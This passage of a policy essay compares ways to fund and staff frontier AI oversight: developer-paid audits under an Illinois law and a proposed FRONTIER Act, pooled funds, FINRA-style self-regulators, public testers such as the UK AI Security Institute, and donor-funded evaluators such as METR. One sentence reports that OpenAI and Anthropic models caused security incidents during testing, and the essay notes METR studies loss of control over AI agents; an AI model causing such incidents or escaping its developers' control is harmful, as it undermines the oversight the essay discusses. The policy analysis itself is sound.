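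An earlier version of the proposal would have authorised more public money. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June, authorised $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Congress would still have had to appropriate the money, because an authorisation only permits spending. King notes that the draft also gave the center a part in the verification system.

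Audits paid for by developers can greatly reduce the public budget needed for oversight, but they cannot eliminate it. If the government cuts that budget too far, nobody will be able to tell a good verifier from a lenient one, and the threat to revoke a licence will have little force.

### The November redraft

In November 2026 Trahan began rewriting the bill. The new version would add audit and disclosure requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. It would also expand safety incident reporting. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports, citing Politico, that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

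The other major change is to the bill's limits on state laws. The July version would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in several areas, including outside audits, and Trahan's office listed the Illinois law among the bill's targets. The revised version would let states keep laws that protect the public better than the federal one, according to a summary Trahan released on November 19, as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Trahan had not published the full text by November 29. Neither account mentions any change to who hires or pays the verifiers.

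The difference would matter to a developer with $600 million in annual revenue that has spent $900 million on AI over three years. Its revenue is high enough to require an audit in Illinois, but its spending is too low to require one under the FRONTIER Act. If the July version displaced the Illinois rule, the company would not need an audit. Under the redraft, Illinois could argue that its rule is more protective and should still apply.

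Illinois will let companies comply by following a federal law that its agency accepts as equivalent, so a developer covered by both laws might need only one audit. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that Illinois, unlike California and New York, will accept a federal law only if it includes independent audits.

Representative Ted Lieu is writing a separate bill on AI testing and auditing (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026), but Congress may take a long time to pass an AI law. At a panel in December, a Utah legislator and a privacy advocate both doubted that a comprehensive federal law would arrive within a year (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). Illinois may therefore be the first place to show how well these audits work.

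### What developers would still control

Legislators in Illinois, Washington and Brussels have mostly restricted the developer's influence over an audit's price and scope. They have done much less to limit the developer's power to choose and replace its auditor.

| Power | Illinois audit | FRONTIER Act verifier | EU platform audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the overseer | Developer, from competent firms with no financial interest | Developer, from licensed firms | Platform, from firms that pass independence tests |
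| Setting the price | Negotiated, but cannot depend on results | Negotiated, subject to future regulations | Negotiated, but cannot depend on results |
| Setting the scope | Legislature, though the developer writes the framework | Legislature, Under Secretary and verifier | Legislature and Commission |
| Deciding on renewal | Developer | Developer, while the firm has a licence | Platform, for up to ten years in a row |
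| Setting the total budget | Developers, contract by contract | Developers, contract by contract | Platforms, contract by contract |

Even with the limits on scope, an Illinois developer keeps a good deal of control, because it writes the framework that the auditor will use. Suppose one developer promises to run two safety tests on each model and runs both, while another promises 20 and runs 18. The second may have to explain a deviation, although it ran nine times as many tests. Illinois requires each framework to cover ten subjects but does not set a minimum amount of testing. The FRONTIER Act would do better here, because the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks and the verifier would assess whether the precautions were adequate.

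The remaining danger on price is that developers will buy cheap, shallow audits. Professional standards can prevent that only if they specify how much work an audit needs. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, told the December panel that legislators must first define what an AI audit measures and what standard a company has to meet. His point is fair, though he represents companies that might like to delay audits. Until such a standard exists, an auditor has little evidence to justify another three months of work to a client who wants to pay for only three weeks.

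Renewal is the most worrying of the powers that remain. Suppose a verifier has four clients that each pay $10 million a year, and it will lose one if it reports a serious fault. If it reports the fault, it earns $30 million. If it keeps quiet, it earns $40 million unless the government finds out and revokes its licence, in which case it earns nothing. Keeping quiet therefore earns more on average whenever the chance of losing the licence is below 25%.

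With 20 such clients, a verifier that cared only about money would profit from keeping quiet only if its chance of being caught were below 5%. With one client, it would profit from keeping quiet unless it was certain to be caught. Real auditors also care about honesty and their future income, but the example shows why depending on a single client is dangerous. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) includes a limit on such dependence among its proposed rules for auditor independence.

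A strict limit on the share of an audit firm's income that can come from one client would be difficult to meet in such a small industry. A firm whose only clients were five developers paying equal fees would get 20% of its income from each. To get below that, it would have to find other customers, such as banks and hospitals that use AI, and hire people who understand those customers' problems.

The government could also make it riskier for verifiers to stay silent about problems. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment at any time to check a verifier's findings, but it does not require a different verifier to do the work. A rival firm would provide a better test because it would have no earlier report of its own to defend.

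Keith reports that Representative Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, told the panel that legislators in his state were discussing whether to require audits and how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors. The legislators also want to avoid expanding the government. Those aims are compatible, because a state could leave the auditing to private firms and take over only the choice of which firm audits which developer.

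## The case for a body between the developer's money and the assessor

A legislature that trusts private auditors but does not trust developers to pick them can put an intermediary between the two. For AI, reformers have proposed either a fund that hires outside assessors or an industry-funded regulator with its own examiners.

### A pooled fund

Many of the organisations that test AI models are small, so a single developer's contract can make up much of their income. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, proposed that developers stop hiring these organisations directly and pay into a common fund instead. It would work roughly like this:

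1. Each leading developer contributes a share of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. The authors suggest 0.05%.
2. The fund decides which assessors qualify. They would need good internal security and a record in red-teaming, which means attacking a model on purpose to find its faults.
3. The fund selects an assessor for each developer and pays the bill.
4. After a set period, the fund gives that developer a different assessor.

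Koivula and Tlaie put the contribution at about $10 million to $50 million per company, based on capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion. They compared this contribution to what large American companies pay for financial audits. Capital spending has since grown a good deal, so the same rate would now bring in more.

An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. Keeping the developers at a distance would also reduce the antitrust risk of competitors pooling their money. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, would recruit the first members and provide the initial funding. Assessors would have a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

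The main benefit is that an assessor no longer loses a client by writing a harsh report, because the fund assigns the work. But the assessor now has to please the fund's managers, so a great deal depends on what they want.

Their plan does not oblige anyone to contribute. Suppose five developers pay $30 million each and one leaves after a damaging report. The assessor keeps its contract, but the fund loses 20% of its income, and its managers may hesitate to send the same assessor to another member. A developer can also refuse to join. The least careful company has the most to gain from refusing, and its competitors would then be paying for scrutiny that it escapes.

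Koivula and Tlaie were inspired by TÜV, the German inspection organisations. After a boiler explosion at a brewery killed one person in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs set up an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. But an AI developer has a weaker reason to pay for inspections voluntarily than a factory owner, who would lose the factory if a boiler exploded, because most of the harm from AI could fall on other people.

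Insurers could strengthen that reason by charging less to companies that pass an assessment. Koivula and Tlaie acknowledge that this is difficult when the possible damage is global, and they want liability laws that make developers pay for harm. More directly, a legislature could make the contributions compulsory, in which case a levy would finance the fund.

The body would also need a legal right to see the models. Developers now grant outside testers access at their own discretion, under nondisclosure agreements and one release at a time, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Under those conditions, a developer could still decide how much an assessor saw, even if it had no say in choosing the assessor.

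### England's council auditors

The best evidence on whether central appointment makes auditors more honest comes from an experiment with pollution audits in Gujarat, India. England's local councils provide evidence on whether the appointing body pays auditors enough.

Until 2015 a public body called the Audit Commission appointed the councils' auditors. A 2014 law abolished it and let each council choose an auditor or join a national scheme, and nearly all joined. The scheme's operator, Public Sector Audit Appointments (PSAA), picks an accounting firm for each council, sets the fee, collects it from the council and pays the firm. A council in the scheme therefore can't replace its auditor because it dislikes the auditor's report.

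PSAA bought the audits by competitive tender and cut the standard fees by 23% from the 2018–19 accounts onwards. In 2020 Sir Tony Redmond, who reviewed the system for the government, concluded that fees were at least 25% lower than the work required. Auditors missed the deadline for 40% of the 2018–19 audits, and for the 2022–23 accounts they finished only five of 467 audits on time.

Low fees also made it hard to attract firms. When PSAA sought bids again in 2022, so few firms wanted the work that it warned councils to expect total fees to rise by about 150%. The government eventually dealt with the backlog by setting deadlines for old accounts. Auditors who had not finished by then issued "disclaimed" opinions on hundreds of audits, declining to say whether the accounts were right.

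Fees were one of several causes. Firms were also short of trained staff, the accounting regulator had demanded more work on property and pension valuations, and some councils produced their accounts late or badly. But the fees left firms little money to deal with any of this.

PSAA belongs to the councils' association and returns surplus money to the councils, so the councils benefit when their audits are cheap. A fund that grew out of the Frontier Model Forum could face similar pressure to keep fees low. It would also be buying from a much smaller profession. If it pushed fees down and two or three assessors left the field, there might be nobody to replace them.

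The 0.05% contribution offers some protection, because a developer would owe the same amount whether its assessment cost $5 million or $25 million. As long as the fund did not refund what it saved, a developer's only gain from a cheap assessment would be less scrutiny. The fund would still have to work out what a proper assessment costs before asking for bids, since firms competing on price alone tend to offer less work.

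### How FINRA is funded and governed

The other kind of intermediary employs its own examiners and can both write rules and check compliance. The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory organisation for American brokerage firms. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA.

FINRA's members pay for it, and it receives no appropriation from Congress. Members owe an annual assessment based on their gross income, a fee on securities sales and a charge for each registered employee, along with fees for services such as registration. FINRA's board approves its budget, but FINRA must file changes to its fees with the SEC, which can suspend those changes.

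A firm that wants to sell securities to the public can hardly avoid joining FINRA, so most of FINRA's charges work like a levy, even though a private body collects them. The need for membership also gives FINRA's penalties force. The Cato Institute (2026) points out that such an organisation can investigate its members, fine them and exclude them from the market.

The board has 12 public governors and 10 industry governors. Public governors cannot have a material business relationship with a member firm, and industry governors must have a current or recent association with one (Thomas 2026, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*).

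*A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) collects several complaints that FINRA is too lenient. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of serving brokerages over the investors it should protect. Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply properly.

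The consultancy SLCG looked at how FINRA used a new power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted". FINRA labelled no firms in the first year, although SLCG identified at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. SLCG is not a neutral judge, because it advises firms involved in securities litigation, and it worked only from public information. Bennett's criticism is harder to dismiss because it comes from an insider.

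Neither complaint shows that fees caused the leniency. Few of FINRA's more than 3,000 member firms matter much to its budget, and the large brokerages that do could have won leniency in other ways, since they also have more lawyers and more jobs to offer its examiners. An AI body with five or six members would depend far more on each member's fees.

### Hassabis's standards body

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a federally overseen standards body for AI, similar to FINRA, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* on July 14, 2026. Its money would "likely mostly come from industry", so that it could afford world-class technical staff and the computing needed for large-scale tests.

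Developers would at first share new models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body would consult developers when designing its first tests and later build private ones, so that companies could not train their models to pass them. It might also coordinate a slowdown if the danger justified one.

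Funding is especially important for that last role because a body that depends on its members' money might have to tell all of them to give up additional income. Hassabis does not explain how the members would divide the cost, whether they could refuse to pay, or who would approve the budget.

The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Demis Hassabis told Axios that independent members would form the majority (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*). He hoped the body would be operating before the end of 2026.

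People who rarely agree supported the proposal. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed it. Kahn reports that Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who now leads research at an AI safety nonprofit, understood the practical reasons for starting with a voluntary scheme but wanted a precise plan for making it mandatory. Bengio also asked for independent audits of whether companies meet the body's standards.

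### The Treasury-backed plan

A few days later, news emerged that the Trump administration was considering something similar. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC, and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing the plan. According to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), it was unclear how the regulator would get its money. In August, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) noted that Senator Dave McCormick was also warming to the FINRA model.

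Mark Zuckerberg of Meta then reportedly called President Trump to oppose the plan, arguing that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. The proposal survived the call, according to The Next Web's *Every binding AI review Washington has proposed has come back voluntary*, but had stalled by late September. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that a draft executive order had failed to win enough support inside the administration.

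Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had also spoken against new AI regulation. The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* (李, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by The Information.

The three companies are now planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would have no government oversight. They hope to launch it by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors. Members of the working group disagree about whether it should also test models itself. They do not expect to include Meta in the first round of assessments.

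Certifying auditors is a much weaker step than appointing them. Certification removes the least qualified firms, but if a developer can still choose any auditor on the approved list and pay it directly, the developer still decides whether to renew that auditor's contract.

A federal version could still return. On October 4 Trump set up a task force on AI under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days to make recommendations, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). That puts the deadline at about February 1, 2027. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may allow the industry to set up a self-regulatory organisation.

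For now, the administration is relying on audits that developers buy. On December 3, the signatories of its voluntary accord each agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

### Thomas's levy on computing

Mark Thomas, a lawyer by training who has worked at the White House budget office, has filled in many of the details that Hassabis left out. Thomas wants Congress to create a self-regulatory organisation that every American developer of a model above 10²⁶ training operations would have to join. Its budget would pass through four stages:

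1. The organisation drafts a budget.
2. A government supervisor approves it or sends it back.
3. Companies that provide computing power pay an assessment to cover it.
4. Those companies raise their prices and so recover the money from their customers.

Congress would set a minimum and maximum assessment as percentages of spending on computing. If that spending were $300 billion a year and the limits were 0.05% and 0.15%, the organisation could collect between $150 million and $450 million. If the supervisor approved $200 million, the rate would be about 0.07%.

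The minimum would stop a hostile supervisor from underfunding the organisation, and the maximum would stop it from growing without Congress's consent. Because this is a cost-recovery levy with limits, it mostly avoids rewarding the organisation for the industry's growth. If a pause in training halved spending on computing, the limits would fall to $75 million and $225 million, but the organisation could still collect its $200 million by doubling the rate.

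Thomas chose computing providers partly to weaken the developers' hold on the money. A developer that threatened to leave would take away only the portion of the assessment that it pays through its computing bill. The levy would also reach foreign and open-weight models that run on American computers, whose developers might never pay a membership fee. (Open-weight models are ones that anybody can download and run.)

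But the big computing providers have ties to the developers. Google sells computing and builds frontier models, and Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that Anthropic's largest investors, suppliers and customers include big technology companies. A levy on providers could therefore shift financial influence from a few developers to a few cloud companies that want those developers to succeed. Congress would also have to count computing that a company supplies to itself, or developers with their own data centres would pay nothing.

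The levy has to be large because Thomas expects good AI engineers to cost about $1 million a year each. At that price, the entire $10.4 million New York gave DIGIT would pay for about ten of them. Thomas accepts that Congress could let a public agency charge the industry and pay such salaries, but argues that it never does.

The proposals differ most in how much they settle about money:

| Design | Who pays | Is payment compulsory? | Who assesses the models? | Who approves the budget? |
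|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koivula and Tlaie's fund | Leading developers, perhaps with donors | No | Outside firms picked by the fund | The fund, within what contributions bring in |
| Hassabis's standards body | Mostly industry | Not specified | The body, with federal agencies and perhaps outside auditors | Not specified |
| Treasury-backed plan | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| The companies' own Standards Authority | Not announced | No law requires it | Undecided | Not announced |
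| Thomas's organisation | Computing providers | Yes | The organisation's own examiners | Government supervisor |

### Would the industry capture it?

People who warn of capture worry about two outcomes. One is a body that goes easy on its members. The Council on Foreign Relations compares industry funding to the credit-rating business, where bond issuers pay for the ratings, an arrangement that damaged public trust in the 2008 financial crisis.

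The other risk is a body whose rules only its largest members can afford to follow. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, raised this objection in November to a plan for legal mandates proposed by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Sacks argued that big labs can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but companies that make small custom models cannot, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Existing developers could also use a self-regulatory organisation to decide who counts as a frontier developer, so Thomas would have the supervisor set that threshold.

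Thomas's main protection against leniency is a board on which independent governors outnumber industry governors by two or three. That margin is thin, because on a board like FINRA's, with 12 independent members and 10 from industry, the industry members can win any vote by staying united and persuading two others.

The choice of independent governors therefore matters more than their number. Under Thomas's design, a candidate would need majority support from the industry governors as well as from the sitting independent ones. Thomas wants governors whom the industry respects, but this rule would also let the industry reject anyone it considered too severe. The supervisor could veto a weak candidate but could not appoint someone the industry had blocked.

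The Council on Foreign Relations reports concern about "composition drift", in which the public members' own conflicts of interest gradually shift the board away from public priorities. It proposes that developers pay for shared testing tools, but that no industry money pay for deciding what "safe" and "tested" mean.

A board can also protect the organisation from politicians. The president can now remove the heads of independent federal agencies at will, so Thomas argues that a private board with staggered terms of more than four years would be harder to control than a public commission. Only the board could dismiss its members. An agency independent of AI companies might still reverse its assessment of a dangerous model after an election.

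The government supervisor is the other protection, and Thomas would give it more than a veto. It could ask for a rule on a given subject by a deadline and write one itself if the organisation's answer was inadequate. It could also act directly against a developer that the organisation had failed to discipline, and penalise the organisation for the failure. Thomas expects the threat of intervention to be enough in many cases, because developers would rather write a rule themselves than have officials write it.

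The SEC can already rewrite FINRA's rules but rarely does, so FINRA's record only weakly supports that expectation. But the SEC has become much more involved over time. The Cato Institute describes a gradual transfer of authority, in which the private regulator still does much of the daily work while the government increasingly sets the rules and reviews its decisions.

Thomas also wants to limit the supervisor, in case a president uses it to punish or protect particular companies. The supervisor would have to consult the public, give reasons and defend its rules in court. These limits would slow down an honest supervisor as much as a political one, which is a problem when developers release new models every few months.

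Supervision needs a law to enforce. Ramzanali and Lenhart point out that FINRA enforces securities laws that Congress has built up over nearly a century, and the advocacy group Better Markets doubts that it polices brokers adequately even with those laws. Federal law has nothing comparable for frontier AI. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, concludes that self-regulatory organisations could be part of AI regulation but never all of it. By that standard, the authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning falls short, because it has industry self-regulation like FINRA's without the government regulation that supports it.

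According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Amodei would rather have a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, with the power from the first day to block a model's release.

Thomas's levy on computing would fund the private organisation, but Thomas does not say what would fund the agency supervising it. Congress would probably have to provide that money, as with the FRONTIER Act's verifiers.

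## The case for public money and donations

An overseer can also refuse developers' money and rely on taxes or donations. It then doesn't have to please the developers it oversees or negotiate fees with them. Its income stays the same if a harsh report costs a developer a year of sales, or if the developer moves abroad to avoid the next one.

Taxes can pay for work that no developer would buy. An audit examines the company that ordered it, and a levy collects money only from companies that the law can force to pay, so neither suits tests of foreign models whose developers ignore American regulators. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would use part of its next budget to analyse the most advanced Chinese models, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026).

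Legislators also have to answer for the budget. If ministers cut a public tester's budget, the figure appears in a published document and their opponents can ask why, whereas voters can do little about a developer buying a cheap audit. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026) breaks down its research spending, including the AI Security Institute's share, because a committee of MPs asked it to.

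People who favour a levy object that taxpayers should not have to pay for risks that companies create, but so far the institute's research budget comes to less than £1 a year for each British resident.

A Bloomberg column that Mint republished in September 2026 proposed the British institute as a tester for the leading AI companies, because it has no commercial conflicts of interest and is far from Silicon Valley. The column also argued that a government tester offers a clearer route from finding a fault to making a company fix it. That route does not currently exist in Britain, because the institute has no enforcement powers and developers cooperate with it voluntarily.

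### What governments spend now

The AI Security Institute tests powerful models before their release. DSIT planned to give it £60 million for research and development in 2026–27, £9 million (13%) less than the year before. Then OpenAI's and Anthropic's models caused a series of security incidents during testing, and in October the government promised the institute another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If ministers spread that over four years, it would raise the research budget by half.

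The institute, known as AISI, says it has more than 100 technical staff. Many took a pay cut to join, according to the Bloomberg column, and some came from the companies whose models they test. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to run OpenAI's governance team.

CAISI is much smaller. It has $11 million this year, and the Trump administration has asked Congress to raise that to $28 million for the 2027 fiscal year. The same request would cut the budget of the center's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), by 28%, not counting projects that Congress added. Gates and Szakal don't say how many people work at the center, but its budget is barely larger than the one New York gave DIGIT.

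Few people in Washington openly defend a budget that small. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). In April, 26 organisations asked Congress for more money in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (Americans for Responsible Innovation and others, 2026). They included AI safety groups, a software trade association and the software company Workday, so at least part of the industry wants a better-funded public tester.

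The European Commission's AI Office has 145 staff, but only about half are in its AI safety team or its regulation and compliance team. In July 2026 those teams had 38 and 34 people respectively, a Commission official said in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). A policy researcher at the nonprofit SaferAI estimated that only about 35 people worked on enforcement. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

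Fortune (2026) reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people, but Soares explains that the Commission had only proposed those posts, which depended on the EU's 2027 budget. That budget became law in November. The Brussels Times' *EU boosts 2027 budget to €211.5b, with key research, energy focus* lists what the European Parliament added to the Commission's proposal. The AI Office is not on the list, but posts already in the proposal would not appear there.

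| Body | Money | Staff | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £60 million for research in 2026–27, plus £120 million promised in October 2026 | More than 100 technical staff | Voluntary |
| US CAISI | $11 million, with $28 million requested for 2027 | No figure in its budget presentation | Voluntary |
| EU AI Office, AI safety team | A share of the EU budget | 38 | The Commission can demand it |

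Europe's team is the smallest of those with a known size, but it has the strongest powers. Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and seek fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, as Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Within a month, it had sent more than 30 companies formal requests for information about copyright and training data, and had sent developers of some of the most advanced models requests about safety, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. So a small office that takes no fees for this work can move quickly, but checking the answers against the models will take many more people than sending the questions did.

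A supervisory fee and public money may soon both fund the Commission's oversight of OpenAI. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act, which makes it subject to that law's supervisory fee. The EU's general budget pays for supervision of the models behind ChatGPT.

### Small budgets and public salaries

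These sums are tiny compared with the industry's spending. The four technology companies in the earlier levy example plan to spend about $740 billion on buildings and equipment this year. At that rate, $1.4 million a minute, they would spend the equivalent of CAISI's annual budget every eight minutes.

That comparison exaggerates the problem, because testing a model costs far less than building one. The more serious problem is that testers and developers compete for the same people. The EU's rigid pay scales are slowing the AI Office's recruitment, according to the Swedish report *EU blir världens AI-polis*, published by Dagens PS. Neither a bigger appropriation nor a levy would fix that by itself if new staff still had to accept civil service salaries.

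### Dependence on politicians

Politicians can change a public body's purpose as well as its budget. Britain founded its institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Less than 18 months later, ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and shifted its focus from reliable and ethical AI towards security threats and crime, as Thian reports in *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*. CAISI was also an AI safety institute until the commerce secretary announced a "pro-innovation, pro-science" replacement in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*.

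The extra $17 million requested for CAISI is meant partly for testing cyber, chemical and biological threats, and partly for speeding up the worldwide adoption of American AI. An agency that has to promote American AI has a reason to go easy on American developers, even though none of them pays it.

A legislature can also underfund a regulator without voting to cut its budget. The budget of Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission, whose work includes discrimination by AI systems, has stayed at £17.1 million since 2012. Its chair told a parliamentary committee that this amounted to a 35% cut, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*.

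Foreign governments can also put pressure on regulators. Soares reports that after the European Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a competition law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened serious consequences. Meanwhile, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, complained that enforcement of the AI Act was too weak.

A levy would protect an overseer from only some of this. Even the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which charges the industry for most of its work, needs Congress to approve its spending. Tax funding has one advantage in budget fights, because cutting the overseer's budget saves developers almost nothing directly, whereas under a levy a cut lowers their bills. They may still lobby for a cut to face fewer inspectors.

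### Evaluators that live on donations

A donor can pay for oversight without waiting for a legislature. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a California nonprofit, studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, but says it has never accepted funding from an AI company.

Most of METR's money comes from donors, including the Audacious Project (run by the conference organiser TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and people from the trading firm Jane Street. The UK's AI Security Institute also supports METR, and the European AI Office pays it a small amount for technical advice.

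METR will not take donations from employees of frontier AI companies, or donations that they direct. An earlier policy, which METR's founder Elizabeth Barnes described in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, allowed donations from some employees, though not senior decision-makers, as long as these donations made up less than half of METR's funding. The stricter rule excludes potential donors who know the risks well and may have grown rich from AI. Barnes also wrote that fundraising limits METR's hiring, given what AI companies now pay.

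METR does accept free use of the companies' models. It says it uses "significant free tokens" for its evaluations, research and engineering. A token is a small piece of text that a model reads or writes, and developers normally charge by the token. If a company withdrew the free tokens, METR could buy them for models already on sale, but not for an unreleased model that the company refused to share.

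That gives developers influence even without payment. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR acknowledged that its work relied on good relationships with companies and that this had shaped the process, including its decision to offer them a "silent exit option". METR deserves credit for disclosing this reliance, which shows the limits of a policy that covers only money.

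Governments accept similar help. Britain's new AI biosecurity programme will get £165 million of public money and up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes*. A government could avoid owing developers a favour by paying for its credits or, better, by legally requiring developers to provide access, as the EU has done.

Some evaluators think refusing payment is the wrong model. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research argued for both fair pay for evaluators and rules on conflicts of interest. Epoch AI asks for donations in *Support us*, which also lists paid model evaluations for xAI and a small pilot for Anthropic. Charging has some merit, because when METR tests a model for free, charities cover a cost that the developer could easily afford.

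### What donors want

Donors can have opinions about AI, and an evaluator may need them to give again. People who fear a catastrophe are more likely to fund research on one, so an evaluator that kept finding little danger might lose support. This would push it to overstate danger, the opposite of the pressure from a developer's fee. METR has at least published some work that makes AI look less capable. Its *Why donate?* describes an experiment in which experienced programmers overestimated how much AI tools helped them.

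Donors can also own shares in AI companies. METR lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its supporters, and Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)* records $548,000 from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn through the fund in 2025. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Such an investor could gain from a mild report on Anthropic or a harsh one on a competitor, and METR's ban on gifts from employees does not address investors. There is no sign that Tallinn has influenced any report, and METR has many other donors, so losing one would do it less harm.

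New York's research center at Binghamton University raises the same issue, but less information is available about its donors. Its $55 million in donations and capital is more than five times DIGIT's first-year budget, but The Paypers names none of the donors. Because the center will help review developers' safety frameworks, the public needs to know whether any donor has a financial stake in those developers. The center will also need a lasting source of income, since $55 million spread over five years provides $11 million a year and then runs out.

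### Four questions of fact

People who disagree about funding AI oversight partly disagree about fairness, especially whether taxpayers or developers should bear the cost. But much of the argument turns on four questions that evidence from other industries can help to answer:

1. **Does payment by the client bias auditors?** If auditors report honestly whoever hires them, Illinois can safely let developers choose. If they don't, someone else should make the choice.
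2. **Do industry fees bend public regulators?** If they do, the independence that comes with tax funding may be worth a smaller budget. If a levy-funded regulator is just as strict, refusing the industry's money achieves little.
3. **Do fees bring in enough money?** A levy loses much of its appeal if legislators keep the regulator's budget low anyway, or if the income falls when companies leave.
4. **Can a public inspector correct client-paid audits?** If checking a sample of audits keeps the rest honest, a government could fund a small inspectorate and leave developers to pay for most of the work. If it cannot, the government will need enough staff to examine the models itself.

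## Does payment by the audited firm change what auditors report?

Auditors in several industries have gone easier on clients that chose and paid them, but the size of the effect varies widely. It was very large among polluting factories in India and small in bond ratings and in inspections of clothing and toy factories. Researchers who study company accounts often find no effect.

Part of the difference comes from how well anyone can check an auditor's work. To measure bias, researchers need to know what an honest report would have contained. An engineer can measure the smoke from a chimney again, but researchers have no equivalent way to check a company's true profits.

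### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, samples the wastewater and the boiler gases, and sends a report to the factory and the state's pollution regulator. The regulator can close a factory or have its electricity cut off.

The written rules for auditors were strict. Every team had to have scientific qualifications and get a new certificate every two years, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. The EU, by comparison, lets a large internet platform keep its auditor for ten years.

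*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these rules had not produced honest audits. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper one cost roughly 40,000 rupees at the textile plants that made up most of the sample. At the lower price, many auditors probably skipped measurements and reported figures that would satisfy the regulator.

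The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They identified 473 factories that the audit rule covered around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, and randomly put about half of them into a reformed scheme for 2009 and 2010. The other half went on hiring and paying their own auditors. The reform had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
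2. A central fund paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit and a modest profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced and repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
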